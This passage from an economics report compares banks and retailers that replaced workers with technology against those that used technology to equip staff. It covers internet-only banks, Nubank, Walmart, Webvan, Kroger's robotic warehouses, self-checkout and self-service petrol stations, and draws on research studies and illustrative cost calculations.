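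The internet-only banks also gave a smaller share of their lending to small businesses, 7% compared with 27% at the branch banks. They concentrated on mortgages and other loans that software could assess. Lending to a small business such as a local builder requires knowing the borrower, which was hard to do through a website.

### Did the internet-only banks catch up?

The banks that replaced branches and tellers partly caught up, mostly by growing. In the first quarter, the median bank among the eight that kept this strategy earned about two percentage points less on its assets than the median new branch bank. The gap shrank to about one point by the fifth quarter and to less than half a point by the seventh.

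A bank usually gets larger as it gets older, so either size or experience could explain the improvement. DeYoung separated the two statistically. Experience helped all new banks, but it helped internet-only banks no faster than the others. Size helped internet-only banks more than it helped branch banks. When a branch bank doubled its assets, its return on assets rose by about 0.9 points on average, compared with about 1.5 points for the eight internet-only banks. This makes sense if most of an online bank's costs are fixed. A website and a program that assesses mortgages cost roughly the same for ten thousand customers as for twenty thousand.

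After statistical adjustments, the eight banks earned 2.8 points less on their assets than similar branch banks. If each doubling in size closes the gap by about 0.6 points, a bank would need nearly five doublings to catch up, which would make it roughly 25 to 30 times as large. The estimates are too uncertain to take that number literally, and the simple medians suggest a faster recovery. Either way, an internet-only bank probably needed to be far bigger than most were to match branch banks. According to American Banker's *Ranking Branchless Banks*, the whole group had only about 0.05% of American loans and deposits around that time.

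The owners of internet-only banks gained much less from growth than the return on assets suggests. DeYoung found no sign that growth raised the return on owners' capital faster at these banks than at branch banks. Regulators made internet-only banks hold more capital, and he suspected that this was the reason. If a bank earns 1% on its assets, its owners earn 10% on their money when they provide a tenth of its funding, but 5% when they have to provide a fifth.

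The study's main weakness is its small sample of twelve banks and 75 quarterly observations. But in nearly all of DeYoung's tests, every one of the twelve earned less on its assets than a similar branch bank would have, so one or two very poor performers don't explain the low returns. The study also ended just after the dot-com crash, when internet businesses of all kinds were struggling.

The eight banks later had mixed results. NetBank, the largest, failed in 2007 after mortgage losses. Bank of Internet, which had $154 million in assets in 2001, renamed itself Axos and earned more than $400 million in its 2025 financial year. ING Direct, a branchless bank opened in the United States by the Dutch group ING in 2000, grew to more than seven million customers, and Capital One agreed to buy it for $9 billion in 2011. So the model was viable even then for a bank that grew large enough and lent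 carefully.

In *The performance of internet-only banks*, Shen found that American banks without branches still tended to be less profitable than those with branches from 2009 to 2018, and still had no lower overheads. This is a single, little-known study, but its results are close to DeYoung's.

### Websites added to branches

Banks that used the internet alongside their branches did better than banks that had only branches. *How the Internet affects output and performance at community banks* (DeYoung, Lang and Nolle, 2007) compared the change in results between 1999 and 2001 at 424 community banks that were among the first to let customers make transactions online with the change at 5,175 community banks that had only branches.

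The banks with websites became more profitable, mainly because they earned more from service charges on deposit accounts. Average employee pay also rose. Customers moved money from checking accounts to money market accounts, which pay more interest, but the mix of loans hardly changed. DeYoung and his co-authors concluded that banks and customers used websites to complement branches rather than replace them.

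A bank's website could take over balance enquiries and bill payments, leaving branch staff more time for business loans and other work that customers would pay for. The rise in average pay fits this explanation, but average pay would also have risen if banks had dismissed their lowest-paid tellers or hired a few highly paid programmers, so the study doesn't show that tellers themselves became more valuable.

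Ambitious managers may also have introduced websites and raised fees at the same time, and a comparison of changes can't rule this out. This is a concern because earlier research had found that large and well-run banks were more likely to go online.

The two studies suggest that, around 2000, adding the internet to branches was more profitable than replacing branches with it. The comparison is indirect, because one study covers new banks and the other established ones. A bank's age may matter a good deal, because two earlier studies found that new internet banks earned less than other new banks. Those studies counted any bank with a transactional website as an internet bank. A new bank had to pay to attract customers as well as for the technology, while an established bank already had customers to put online.

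DeYoung expected most online banking to take place at banks that also had branches. The one disadvantage he saw was that these banks split their business between two systems. By his very crude estimate, a bank that handled a quarter of its business online would have to be four times as large as an internet-only bank to get the same savings from scale.

### Nubank

Nubank, which has no branches, has achieved those savings on a scale that probably no one predicted in 2001. It began in São Paulo in 2013, offered a credit card with no annual fee that customers managed on their phones, and later added accounts, loans and investments. By the third quarter of 2025 it had 127 million customers in Brazil, Mexico and Colombia, including more than 60% of Brazilian adults.

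According to its parent company's results for that quarter, Nubank received $13.40 a month in revenue from each active customer and spent about $0.90 a month to serve them. It made a profit of $783 million. Its annualised return on equity was well above those of Brazil's large branch banks, though they use slightly different accounting bases.

| Bank | Return on equity, third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|
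| Nubank | 31% |
| Itaú | 23% |
| Santander Brasil | 18% |
| Bradesco | 15% |
| Banco do Brasil | 8% |

Nubank needed low costs to make this profit. About 83% of its customers were active, and its after-tax profit was roughly $2.50 a month per active customer. If each had cost $4 a month more to serve, Nubank would have made a loss at the same prices.

But "cost to serve" covers only operations such as transactions and customer support. It leaves out a lender's biggest expenses, interest on deposits and losses on unpaid loans, which took up much more of Nubank's revenue than serving customers did. A bank with a $0.90 cost to serve would soon be in trouble if it lent to the wrong people, so Nubank's skill at deciding whom to lend to, and how much, matters at least as much as its lack of branches.

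Itaú's results suggest that a bank with many branches can still be very profitable. It employed more than 90,000 people at the end of 2024, compared with fewer than 10,000 at Nubank, yet it earned a higher return than most banks in the world. Itaú also lends to large companies, sells insurance and manages wealthy people's money, so the two banks are only partly comparable. Like its rivals, it has been closing branches while moving customers to its app. The number of bank branches in Brazil fell from about 23,000 in 2014 to about 17,000 in 2023.

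Nubank also never had tellers to replace. Its success shows that a bank designed around software can beat banks designed around branches, at least in Brazil. It is much weaker evidence that an old bank would benefit from dismissing its tellers, because that bank would have to keep the customers who liked them, pay for redundancies and replace computer systems built over decades.

Nubank also took a long time to become profitable. It lost $365 million in 2022, mostly because of a one-off charge for cancelling its founder's share award. It first earned a substantial full-year profit in 2023, ten years after it began, and investors had to finance its growth until then. A comparison with Itaú after two and a half years, the longest that DeYoung followed any of his banks, would have shown Nubank growing fast and losing money.

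### Digital banks that lost money

Most of Nubank's imitators and contemporaries did worse. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group found that only 13 of the 249 digital banks it counted worldwide were profitable. Many were young, so some of the others were probably on their way to a profit, but starting without branches doesn't guarantee one.

Xinja, an Australian bank with no branches, failed even though customers wanted its product. In early 2020 it attracted large deposits by paying a high interest rate, but it had no loans to earn the money back, so each new saver increased its losses. It gave up its banking licence within about a year and returned the deposits.

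The German bank N26 had millions of customers but lost more than €200 million in 2022. Its regulator had limited how many customers it could add each month because its controls against money laundering were weak. A bank can't leave such controls entirely to an app, and N26 had to hire people and spend heavily to improve them. It reported its first profitable quarter in 2024.

Some large banks also launched branchless brands and soon closed them. JPMorgan Chase closed Finn, its app-based bank, in 2019, about a year after offering it across the United States. In Britain, the Royal Bank of Scotland closed its digital bank Bó about six months after launching it. Both banks still had their branches and other apps, so they could close these brands cheaply, which an independent digital bank can't do.

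Others recovered from early losses. The British bank Monzo lost £116 million in the year to February 2023 and reported its first annual profit a year later, helped by higher interest rates and more lending. Revolut, also based in Britain, made a pre-tax profit of about £1.1 billion in 2024. Both had low operating costs for years before they made these profits.

### What changed after 2000

Several expenses that caused early internet-only banks to fail have since fallen. Their customers had to use other banks' cash machines, and the internet-only bank often paid the fee. Nubank's customers need much less cash because in 2020 Brazil's central bank launched Pix, an instant phone payment system that is usually free. The early banks also had to persuade people to bank on a home computer, whereas Nubank's customers already carry phones, which they can also use to photograph their identity documents.

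Advertising became cheaper for at least some digital banks. Nubank said in its 2021 stock-market listing documents that 80% to 90% of its customers had come without paid marketing, and that it spent about $5 to acquire each new customer.

The greatest difference is probably scale. If a bank's software costs $100 million a year, that is $100 per customer with one million customers and 79 cents with 127 million. DeYoung's evidence suggested that the success of internet-only banks would depend on size, but the largest bank in his sample had only $1.4 billion in assets. He was right that scale matters, but he also expected branchless banks' market share to remain limited, which was too pessimistic, at least for Brazil.

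Nubank's home market was also unusually favourable to newcomers. While Nubank was growing, five banks made about four-fifths of Brazil's loans, and they charged high fees and some of the highest interest rates in the world. A newcomer could undercut them and still earn a wide margin. A 2013 law made it easier for firms to issue cards and handle payments before they had a full banking licence. In the United States, where thousands of banks compete for customers, a branchless bank with the same costs would have made much less profit.

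## Did retailers gain more by replacing staff or by equipping them?

Retailers have gained from both. Barcode scanners saved some work at the till, but chains such as Walmart gained more from using the scanners' sales data to manage their shops and supplies. Automated grocery warehouses have often lost money because they handled too few orders to cover their cost. Self-service supermarkets and petrol stations, which handed much of their employees' work to customers, have lasted for decades.

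### Scanners at the till

In 1974 a Marsh supermarket in Ohio became the first to use a barcode scanner. Until then, employees stuck a price on each item, and cashiers read it and keyed it in. The scanner automated the cashier's reading and typing. It also removed much of the labelling where shops could put prices on the shelf instead of on each item.

In *Raising the Barcode Scanner* (2012), the economist Emek Basker matched census records for American supermarkets to records of which shops had installed scanners. She estimated that scanners raised a shop's labour productivity by about 4.5% in the first few years, with larger gains in shops that sold more packaged goods, which were the most likely to carry barcodes. The productivity gain was small compared with the cost of the equipment, which helps explain why many supermarkets waited to install it. Basker later estimated that scanners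 lowered grocery prices by about 1.4% in their first decade, so customers got part of the saving, as we would expect when rivals can buy the same machine.

Better stock control could be worth more than the labour saved at the till. Consider a hypothetical discount shop that spends $3 million a year on wages and $30 million on the goods it sells. If labour productivity rises by 4.5%, the shop can make the same sales with about 4.3% less labour, saving $129,000 a year. If the scanner data also lets it order smaller amounts more often and hold 40 days of stock instead of 60, that frees $1.6 million. At a holding cost of 10% a year for interest, storage and markdowns, the shop saves another $164,000 a year, and it probably loses fewer sales to empty shelves.

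But a shop can't get this second saving just by installing a scanner. The chain has to connect its tills to its head office, its warehouses have to send smaller and more frequent deliveries, and its suppliers have to print barcodes and respond quickly to orders. Basker and Simcoe noted that most accounts of the late-1990s retail boom give much of the credit to scanning and automated stock control but offer little or no evidence from large samples. They found that manufacturers grew after registering for barcodes, which suggests that the benefits spread to suppliers but doesn't show which retailers gained.

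Doms, Jarmin and Klimek (2003), in *IT Investment and Firm Performance in U.S. Retail Trade*, matched a 1992 investment survey to census data on the sales and employment of 17,129 American retail firms. Among firms with more than 100 workers, putting a ten-percentage-point larger share of investment into computers went with about 2% higher sales per worker. Large firms that invested a greater share in computers also increased their sales per worker faster over the next five years. Smaller firms showed no clear benefit, perhaps because they had fewer shops over which to spread the cost of a stock system.

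The results on growth are suggestive, because the difference between large and small firms was not statistically significant. Sales per worker is also a rough measure for retailers, since a shop that switches from selling socks to televisions will look more productive even if it earns less. Doms and colleagues found no link between spending on computers and opening more shops. They inferred that computers mostly helped with logistics and other costs, and that advertising or the choice of products might explain why some chains expanded. They had no data on how the firms organised work, so the firms that spent heavily on computers could have been automation-first or augmentation-first.

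### Walmart's sales data

Walmart is the best-known example of a retailer built around sales data. By the late 1980s it had scanners in most of its shops and a private satellite network that sent their sales figures to headquarters. In 1991 it introduced Retail Link, a system that let suppliers see how their products were selling in each shop. In its warehouses, staff moved many goods straight from incoming lorries to outgoing ones, so Walmart could supply its shops often without storing much stock.

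Walmart also shared its figures with shop staff. Its founder, Sam Walton, wrote in his autobiography *Made in America* (1992) that department heads, who were often paid by the hour, could see the cost, freight charges and profit margin of what they sold. He wanted them to run their departments like their own small shops. This is very close to what Zuboff meant by "informating". But Walmart also paid low wages and fought unions, so it was augmentation-first in how it shared information, and much less so in how it treated most of its staff.

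The McKinsey Global Institute estimated that in 1987 Walmart had 9% of the American market for general merchandise and was about 40% more productive than its rivals. By 1995 it had 27% of the market and its lead had grown to 48%. Its rivals then copied many of its methods and raised their productivity by 28% in four years, while Walmart raised its own by 22%. Competitors could copy Walmart's reorganisation, but Walmart had tripled its market share before they began to catch up. McKinsey also credited Walmart's very large shops and consistently low prices, so the use of data explains only part of Walmart's success.

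### Webvan and Tesco

Selling groceries online gave retailers a clearer choice between machines and people, because a person or a machine has to collect about 50 products for each order. Webvan, an American company founded in 1996, chose machines. In 1999 it began delivering around San Francisco from a warehouse in Oakland, where carousels brought products to workers and miles of conveyor belts carried away the crates. Webvan designed the warehouse to fill about 8,000 orders a day, as much business as 18 supermarkets might do. It signed a contract worth about $1 billion to build more warehouses before it knew whether the first would make money.

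Webvan's Oakland warehouse never came close to receiving enough orders to run at capacity. The company lost $453 million on sales of $178 million in 2000 and closed in July 2001.

The British supermarket chain Tesco had its staff collect online orders from the shelves of existing shops. A computer on the trolley showed the employee what to pick up next and the best route through the aisles, and one person could collect six orders at a time. Tesco spent tens of millions of pounds on the service, far less than Webvan, and charged customers £5 for delivery. By 2001 it was the largest online grocer in the world and said the online business was profitable, although its figures depended on how much of the shops' rent and other costs it counted against online orders.

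Tesco had other advantages over Webvan, so equipping workers may not fully explain why it did better. Millions of people already shopped at Tesco, while Webvan had to attract every customer through advertising and cheap delivery. Webvan also expanded into new cities while it was still losing money in the first. If it had filled orders by hand, it would still have had too few of them, though it would have lost less on equipment.

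### Orders and distance

It helps to separate automation's effect on the cost of an order from the effects of volume and distance. Suppose collecting an order in a shop costs $12 in wages, while an automated warehouse needs only $4 of labour per order but costs $40,000 a day to own and maintain, however many orders it handles.

| Orders a day | Cost per order, collected in shops | Cost per order, automated warehouse |
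|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $12 | $24 |
| 5,000 | $12 | $12 |
| 10,000 | $12 | $8 |

Automation saves $8 of labour on every order in all three rows, but the warehouse is cheaper only if it handles more than 5,000 orders a day.

The warehouse can get more orders by serving a larger area, but then its vans drive further. If a van and driver cost $40 an hour, a delivery costs $10 when the driver makes four an hour and $20 when the driver makes two. A warehouse with 10,000 widely scattered orders might spend $28 on each, including delivery, while shops close to their customers would spend $22. If the same 10,000 customers lived close together, the warehouse would spend $18. Tesco eventually built separate centres for online orders around London, where it had many orders in a small area and the staff picking them in its shops were getting in shoppers' way.

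### Kroger's automated warehouses

Kroger, one of the largest American supermarket chains, tried automated warehouses again in 2018. Its partner was Ocado, a British online grocer that also sells its technology to other retailers. In Ocado's warehouses, robots run along a grid on top of stacked crates and fetch the crates needed for each order.

According to Food Trade News' *Kroger Reports E-commerce Uptick Amidst Impairments* (2025), Kroger had planned 20 of these warehouses but completed only eight. In November 2025 it announced that it would close three of the eight, in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida. It paid Ocado $350 million and recorded a $2.6 billion loss on the network's value. The network had not met Kroger's financial expectations (The Shelby Report, 2025). The Florida warehouse served an area where Kroger had no supermarkets, so Kroger, like Webvan, had to find new customers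 there.

Ronald Sargent, then Kroger's interim chief executive, said that filling orders from shops made sense in most places because shops are closer to customers and can deliver faster and more cheaply. Newsday reported that Kroger could deliver in under two hours from 97% of its 2,700 shops. Sargent added that automated warehouses were getting better results in some densely populated areas with strong demand. We would expect this from the invented example, and it is why Kroger kept five of the warehouses while it monitored their performance.

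The warehouses also used money that Kroger could have spent elsewhere. Bisnow's *Kroger To Pay $350M To Close Robotic Warehouses* quotes Sargent as saying that the company had put too little capital into its shops because it had put so much into projects such as fulfilment centres. Kroger planned to build 30% more new shops in 2026.

Kroger's online business made its first profit in the first quarter of its 2026 financial year, according to Grocery Dive, and Digital Commerce 360 reported a second profitable quarter. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kroger Q3 2026* (2026) reported that online sales in the third quarter were 16% higher than a year earlier and that online profitability had improved again.

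The closures probably helped, but they don't explain all of the improvement. After a company writes off $2.6 billion of assets, it has less depreciation to subtract from its profit each year. If $2 billion of that was equipment with ten years of use left, yearly profit would rise by $200 million even if nothing else changed. That is half of the $400 million improvement that Kroger expected from its changes in 2026. Kroger had also begun to rely more on delivery companies such as DoorDash, which helped it fill a million orders in the first month of their partnership, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). In the third quarter of 2026, Kroger's sales excluding fuel and newly opened shops grew by only 0.1%, so many of the new online orders may have replaced visits to its shops.

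Ocado has done better with its robots in Britain, its home market. Retail Times' *Ocado Retail gains momentum, but investors remain skeptical, says GlobalData* (2026) reported that its British grocery business, which it owns jointly with Marks & Spencer, increased revenue by 15.1% in the first half of 2026 and handled 554,000 orders a week. Britain is much more densely populated than most of the United States, and Ocado had spent more than 20 years building its customer base there. Its growth shows that people will buy groceries from an automated warehouse, but sales growth is a poor measure of profit.

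Selling the technology to other grocers has been harder. In June 2026, Retail Gazette's *Ocado faces investor pressure as tech growth dream falters* (2026) described growing doubts about whether this business would ever earn what Ocado had promised. dpa-AFX's *OCADO Reports Pretax Profit From Cont. Ops. In H1; FY26 Guidance Unchanged* (2026) then reported that Ocado Group had made a pre-tax profit of £17.1 million in the first half of the year, after a loss of £173.1 million a year earlier. But Kroger's $350 million payment was many times larger than that profit, so if Ocado counted much of it as income in those six months, the rest of the group was still losing money.

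### Walmart's mixture of shops and robots

Walmart avoided the problem of too few orders by automating a different part of its business, the regional warehouses that supply its shops. Robots do much of the sorting and stacking there, while employees collect most online grocery orders in its roughly 4,600 American shops. These warehouses are busy from their first day because they handle what shoppers buy in person as well as online. Walmart expected supply-chain automation to lower its cost per item by about 20%. Its online business first made a profit in the quarter that ended in April 2025, about a year before Kroger's.

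Walmart therefore automated where volume was already high and used people where orders were scattered. It also earns a lot from advertising and from fees paid by other sellers on its website. That income helped its online business become profitable, so it is hard to say how much the robots contributed.

### Self-checkout

With self-checkout, customers scan their own shopping, and one employee can watch six or more tills. The firm saves wages but loses a cashier who would notice when an item had not been scanned.

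Adrian Beck, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, used retailers' data in *Self-Checkout in Retail* (2018) to estimate that a shop where 55–60% of transactions went through self-checkout could expect its stock losses to be 31% higher. In a 2022 survey he ran, retailers around the world blamed self-checkout for as much as 23% of their unexplained losses. These losses include theft and honest mistakes, such as forgetting to scan an item or choosing the wrong kind of apple on the screen. Busy city shops may both use more self-checkout and suffer more theft, so the machines may not have caused all of the 31% difference.

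A retailer can still come out ahead after a loss of this size. Suppose a shop sells $40 million of goods a year and normally loses 1% of that. A 31% increase in losses costs it $124,000. If self-checkout saves the work of five cashiers at $35,000 each, the shop saves $175,000 in wages. After subtracting the extra losses and $25,000 a year for the machines, it gains $26,000. If self-checkout saved the work of only four cashiers, the shop would lose $9,000. Small differences in theft or staffing can decide whether self-checkout is profitable, so it isn't surprising that chains have come to different conclusions.

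Dollar General, an American discount chain whose shops often have only two or three employees on duty, removed self-checkout from about 12,000 shops in 2024. It later reported losing less stock and earning higher margins, though it had also cut its product range and worked to reduce staff turnover. Target limited most of its self-checkouts to customers with ten items or fewer. The British supermarket chain Booths removed the machines from all but two of its shops in 2023, mainly because customers disliked them.

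Other chains have expanded self-checkout. Aldi added it to many of its American shops, even though its cashiers are known for their speed. Costco removed its machines in 2013, brought them back a few years later and then assigned more staff to watch them. Sam's Club, a warehouse chain owned by Walmart, encourages customers to scan products with their phones as they shop, and uses cameras at the exit to check their trolleys. Only members can shop at Sam's Club and Costco, so both chains know who their customers are, which probably discourages theft.

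Most large chains have kept both self-checkouts and cashiers. A customer with three items often prefers the machine, while a family with a full trolley would take a long time and make more mistakes using it. If retailers had found that replacing cashiers always lost money, many more would have followed Booths in removing self-checkouts.

### Amazon's shops without cashiers

Amazon tried to remove the till. In 2018 it opened its first Amazon Go shop to the public in Seattle. Cameras and shelf sensors recorded what customers picked up, and Amazon charged them after they left. It later put the system, called Just Walk Out, into some of its Amazon Fresh supermarkets.

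The system needed more people than it appeared to. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that workers had reviewed about 70% of purchases in 2022. Amazon disputed this and said the reviewers mostly labelled data to improve the software. Also in 2024, Amazon removed the system from its American Fresh supermarkets and replaced it with trolleys that scan products as customers put them in.

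In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close its remaining Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh shops and turn some of them into branches of Whole Foods, the supermarket chain it had bought in 2017. It still sells Just Walk Out to other businesses, and by then more than 300 places were using it, including stadiums, airports and hospitals. Saving time is worth a lot in a stadium, which sells a small range of products at high prices to thousands of people who want a drink in the same fifteen minutes. A supermarket, by contrast, has thousands of products and earns only a few cents on each dollar of sales.

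Amazon's shops would probably have struggled even with cashiers, because Fresh had many established competitors and gave customers few reasons to switch. Their closure is weak evidence against automation in general, but it suggests that removing cashiers was not a big enough attraction to support a chain.

### Tablets on restaurant tables

The best evidence that retailers can profit from technology that helps staff comes from restaurants. In *At Your Service on the Table* (2020), Fangyun Tan and Serguei Netessine studied an American chain that put small tablets on its tables. Customers could use them to order, pay or call a waiter, but waiters still served the food and looked after customers.

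The chain introduced the tablets in some restaurants before others, so Tan and Netessine could compare how results changed in restaurants with and without them. The tablets raised the average bill by about 1% and shortened meals by nearly 10%, which together raised sales per minute at each table by about 11%. The tablets automated payment, which often keeps people waiting at the end of a meal, and so gave waiters more time for the rest of their work.

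How much the restaurant profits from this depends on how busy it is. When customers are queuing, a table that becomes free 10% sooner can be used for another party. When it's quiet, the restaurant gains only the 1% on each bill, unless it can manage with fewer waiters. The study compared restaurants with and without tablets, so it can't show whether the chain would have earned more by using the tablets to cut staff.

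An experiment at the clothing chain Gap came closer to testing reorganisation itself. Researchers led by Joan Williams, Susan Lambert and Saravanan Kesavan worked with 28 shops in Chicago and San Francisco and randomly chose which would give employees more stable hours. Employees in those shops could also use a phone app to swap shifts without asking a manager. Sales there rose about 7% compared with the other shops, and labour productivity about 5%. Random assignment rules out the possibility that better managers had chosen the new schedules. But the app was only one part of the change, and the experiment lasted less than a year.

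### Well-staffed chains

Zeynep Ton, who teaches operations management at MIT, argues that retailers can combine good jobs with low prices. In *The Good Jobs Strategy* (2014) she described four chains that do this: Costco, Trader Joe's, the Spanish supermarket chain Mercadona, and the American petrol and convenience retailer QuikTrip. They pay and train their staff well, teach them several jobs and employ slightly more people than they expect to need. They afford this by selling a smaller range of products and standardising routine work.

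At Mercadona, new employees received about four weeks of training, and most staff had permanent contracts. When the tills were quiet, cashiers could stack shelves or help customers find things. In 2008 Mercadona's sales per employee were 18% higher than those of other Spanish supermarkets. It also invested heavily in automated warehouses, partly to spare workers heavy lifting, so its success doesn't mean that retailers should avoid automation.

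Ton chose these four chains because they had succeeded, which limits what we can conclude from them. Like the British surveys of surviving manufacturers, her sample leaves out any firms that followed the same strategy and failed. In earlier research, she found that shops owned by the American bookseller Borders became more profitable when they had more staff, yet Borders went out of business in 2011. Even a well-staffed bookshop could lose its customers to Amazon and e-books.

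Other research suggests that many retailers employ too few people. Marshall Fisher, Santiago Gallino and Serguei Netessine used past data from one chain to predict which of its shops would gain from more staff. The chain then added staff in 168 of them, and sales rose by about 5%, more than enough to cover the extra wages. The researchers had picked the shops with the most to gain, so the result doesn't show that every shop should hire more people.

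Walmart's experience shows how long such an investment can take to pay off. In early 2015 only 16% of its American shops met the company's targets for customer service. Walmart raised its lowest wages, trained more of its staff and gave them better equipment, and by the following year about 75% of shops met the targets. Sales in existing shops grew again. But the operating profit of its American shops fell from $21.3 billion in the year to January 2015 to $17.7 billion two years later. It did not exceed the earlier figure until the year to January 2022.

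This decline resembles the dip that De Neve and colleagues expect from augmentation-first firms, though it lasted much longer than most managers would tolerate. Higher wages caused only part of it, because Walmart was also cutting prices and spending heavily on its online business in those years. A smaller, heavily indebted chain might not have been able to wait that long.

### Self-service that lasted

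Self-service is probably the most successful case of replacing workers in retail. Until the early 20th century, grocery customers stood at a counter while a clerk fetched what they wanted. In 1916 Clarence Saunders opened the first Piggly Wiggly in Memphis, where customers picked goods from the shelves themselves. The chain grew to more than 2,000 shops by the early 1930s, and nearly all supermarkets now use self-service.

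Saunders later tried to replace workers with machines. At his Keedoozle shops, the first of which opened in 1937, customers put a key into a slot beside each product they wanted, and conveyor belts brought the goods to the till. The machinery couldn't cope at busy times and often broke down, and the last shop closed in 1949.

Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017), in *Customer-Employee Substitution*, explain why self-service often succeeds where machines fail. Some tasks need a person who can see, move around and deal with the unexpected, but that person can be the customer, who is already there and knows what he or she wants. This isn't strictly automation, because a customer rather than a machine takes over most of the task, but it has a similar effect on the firm's wage bill.

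The best data come from petrol stations. The share of American stations that let drivers fill their own tanks rose from about 8% in 1972 to about 80% in 1992. Basker and colleagues used census records from 1977 to 1992 to estimate that self-service reduced the number of attendants needed by about a quarter, for example from four to three at a station that sold 700,000 gallons a year. Stations in states with higher minimum wages moved further towards self-service, which suggests that saving labour was an important motive.

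The wages saved were small compared with the discount customers got. At a typical station with both kinds of pump, changing one pump to self-service saved about $1,680 a year in wages, in 1992 dollars. But self-service petrol was about 7% cheaper, so the station gave up between $5,740 and $10,740 in revenue. Basker and colleagues think that full-service pumps were charging extra to drivers who would pay for convenience. Most stations evidently could not rely on this, since full service almost disappeared. Stations with only self-service pumps also sold more per pump, about 151,000 gallons a year compared with 105,500 at full-service stations.

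Self-service makes a gas station look more productive than it is, because output per worker leaves out the customer's work. At stations without a shop or repair business, this raised measured output per worker by 7.5% in 1977 and by 20% in 1992. The omission doesn't matter to an owner, who pays for the customer's work only through a lower price. But a researcher who compared self-service and full-service stations by gallons per employee would overstate how much self-service had improved efficiency.

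Self-service stations were also more likely to have a convenience shop (about 73%, compared with 22% of full-service stations) and less likely to have a repair shop (4%, compared with 56%). Although each pump needed fewer attendants, total employment at places that sold petrol rose from 721,000 in 1977 to 817,000 in 1992, because stations became larger, stayed open longer and needed people to run the shops. Banks had similarly found other work for tellers after installing cash machines. But the new cashier jobs at petrol stations did not necessarily go to former attendants.

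New Jersey and Oregon banned self-service throughout this period, and fewer than 5% of pumps in places with a ban were self-service, compared with about 70% elsewhere. Full service could therefore survive for decades where no station was allowed to compete by dropping it. In the rest of the country, full-service stations had to compete with cheaper self-service ones, and by the early 1990s few drivers would still pay the difference. Oregon began to relax its ban in 2018, according to the Cato Institute.

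## Did competition drive out the firms that chose badly?

Many weak American factories and shops closed in the 1980s and 1990s, but the factories that closed tended to have less advanced technology than those that stayed open. Researchers who tracked closures did not record how firms organised work, so it is unclear whether automation-first firms closed more often than augmentation-first ones. Badly run firms often lasted for decades, and some firms that had automated too much changed course in time to survive.

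### Three meanings of "punished"

People who say that competition punished firms for replacing workers may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Data needed to test it |
|---|---|
| Replacing workers brought worse results than augmenting them | Profit or total factor productivity at automation-first and augmentation-first firms that were alike before they bought the technology |
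| Firms lost customers or closed because they had replaced workers | Market shares and closure dates for both kinds of firm, with enough detail to rule out other causes, such as debt or a dull product |
| This happened regularly | A full list of the firms that chose each strategy, drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out |

A claim higher in the table can be true even if the ones below it are false. A shop chain that earns 4% on its capital when it could have earned 6% by training its staff has chosen badly, but it can stay open as long as its owners accept 4%. Webvan closed after losing a large sum on its automated warehouse, but a single closure can't establish a pattern, and Webvan had too few customers to survive anyway.

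Most of the evidence from car plants, machine shops and computer users concerns only the first claim. Testing the other two requires data on firms that lost ground or closed, and surveys of surviving firms leave out that data.

### Factories that closed

In 1988 the Census Bureau surveyed about 10,000 American factories on their use of 17 advanced technologies, from computer-aided design to robots. The factories made metal goods, machinery, electronics, vehicles and instruments. *The role of technology use in the survival and growth of manufacturing plants* (Doms, Dunne and Roberts, 1995) used data of this kind to study which factories closed and which grew.

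The study estimated two equations, one for the chance that a plant failed and one for the growth of the plants that survived. Looking at growth alone would have been misleading, because a closed plant has no growth rate. Suppose ten plants with old equipment employ 100 people each. Three close, and the other seven each add five workers. The average survivor has grown by 5%, but total employment has fallen from 1,000 to 735.

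Plants that used more of the technologies were more likely to survive, and those that survived added jobs faster than their competitors. *Trade, Technology, and Plant Performance* (Jensen and Musick, 1996) reports survival rates from the same survey for 1987 to 1992. It counts a plant as high-tech if it used more of the technologies than the median plant of its size.

| Workers in 1987 | Low-tech, no exports | High-tech, no exports | Low-tech exporters | High-tech exporters |
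|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 69% | 78% | 80% | 86% |
| 100–249 | 72% | 84% | 84% | 89% |
| 250–499 | 77% | 83% | 87% | 90% |
| 500 or more | 81% | 92% | 91% | 93% |

High-tech plants survived more often in every size group, whether or not they exported. Among plants that did not export, the advantage was about eight percentage points after Jensen and Musick controlled for size and industry. Like the robot studies from Spain and France, this is evidence that firms do no worse by automating than by doing nothing.

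The technology may not be why these plants survived. Well-run plants may have bought more equipment and also been less likely to fail. Jensen and Musick made no causal claim, and they described earlier research in which high-tech plants were more productive, but plants that added technology did not raise their productivity any faster than others.

The number of technologies a plant uses is also a poor measure of how much labour it has replaced. A plant with a robot and a driverless cart has the same count as one with design software and a computer network, but it has probably replaced more labour. Beede and Young (1996), in *Patterns of Advanced Technology Adoption and Manufacturing Performance*, criticised earlier studies for relying on such counts. According to Jensen and Musick, Beede and Young found that plants with the same number of technologies performed quite differently depending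 on which ones they had combined.

Automation-first plants could therefore have closed much more often than augmentation-first plants, though the survival figures are not evidence that they did. Among small plants that didn't export, 22% of the high-tech ones closed, compared with 31% of the low-tech ones. Suppose half of the high-tech plants were automation-first and the other half were augmentation-first. If the automation-first plants closed as often as the low-tech plants, only 13% of the augmentation-first plants closed. The closure rate for automation-first plants could have been as high as 44%, but only if no augmentation-first plants closed.

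In plant data, a closure counts as a failure even if it has nothing to do with bankruptcy. In a study of American factory closures, Bernard and Jensen found that a plant was more likely to close if it belonged to a firm with several plants or had recently changed owners. A company that has two similar factories but needs only one may shut the other, even if it is profitable.

Bernard and Jensen also found that plants closed more often in industries facing growing competition from low-income countries, especially if they paid low wages and relied heavily on labour. Plants with more capital and higher productivity closed less often, as did those that paid above-average wages. Foreign competition therefore seems to have hurt low-wage, labour-intensive firms most. That high-wage plants survived more often is compatible with the case for augmentation, since skilled workers cost more, but a plant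 that had dismissed its least skilled workers would also have paid a higher average wage.

### New shops for old

In American retail, competition removed weak businesses on a large scale. In *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006) used data on individual shops to identify the sources of the industry's labour productivity growth in the 1990s.

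An industry can become more productive because existing shops improve or because better shops replace worse ones. In a town with two shops of ten workers each, the chain shop might sell $120,000 of goods per worker and the independent shop $80,000, for an average of $100,000. If the independent closes and another chain opens a shop like the first one, the average rises by 20% to $120,000, although neither of the original shops has improved. The average would rise just as much if the independent instead raised its own sales to $120,000 per worker, but then all of the growth would come from an existing shop improving.

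Foster and her co-authors separated these sources and found that nearly all of the growth came from new shops replacing much less productive ones that closed. The productivity gap between closing independent shops and new branches of large national chains contributed most.

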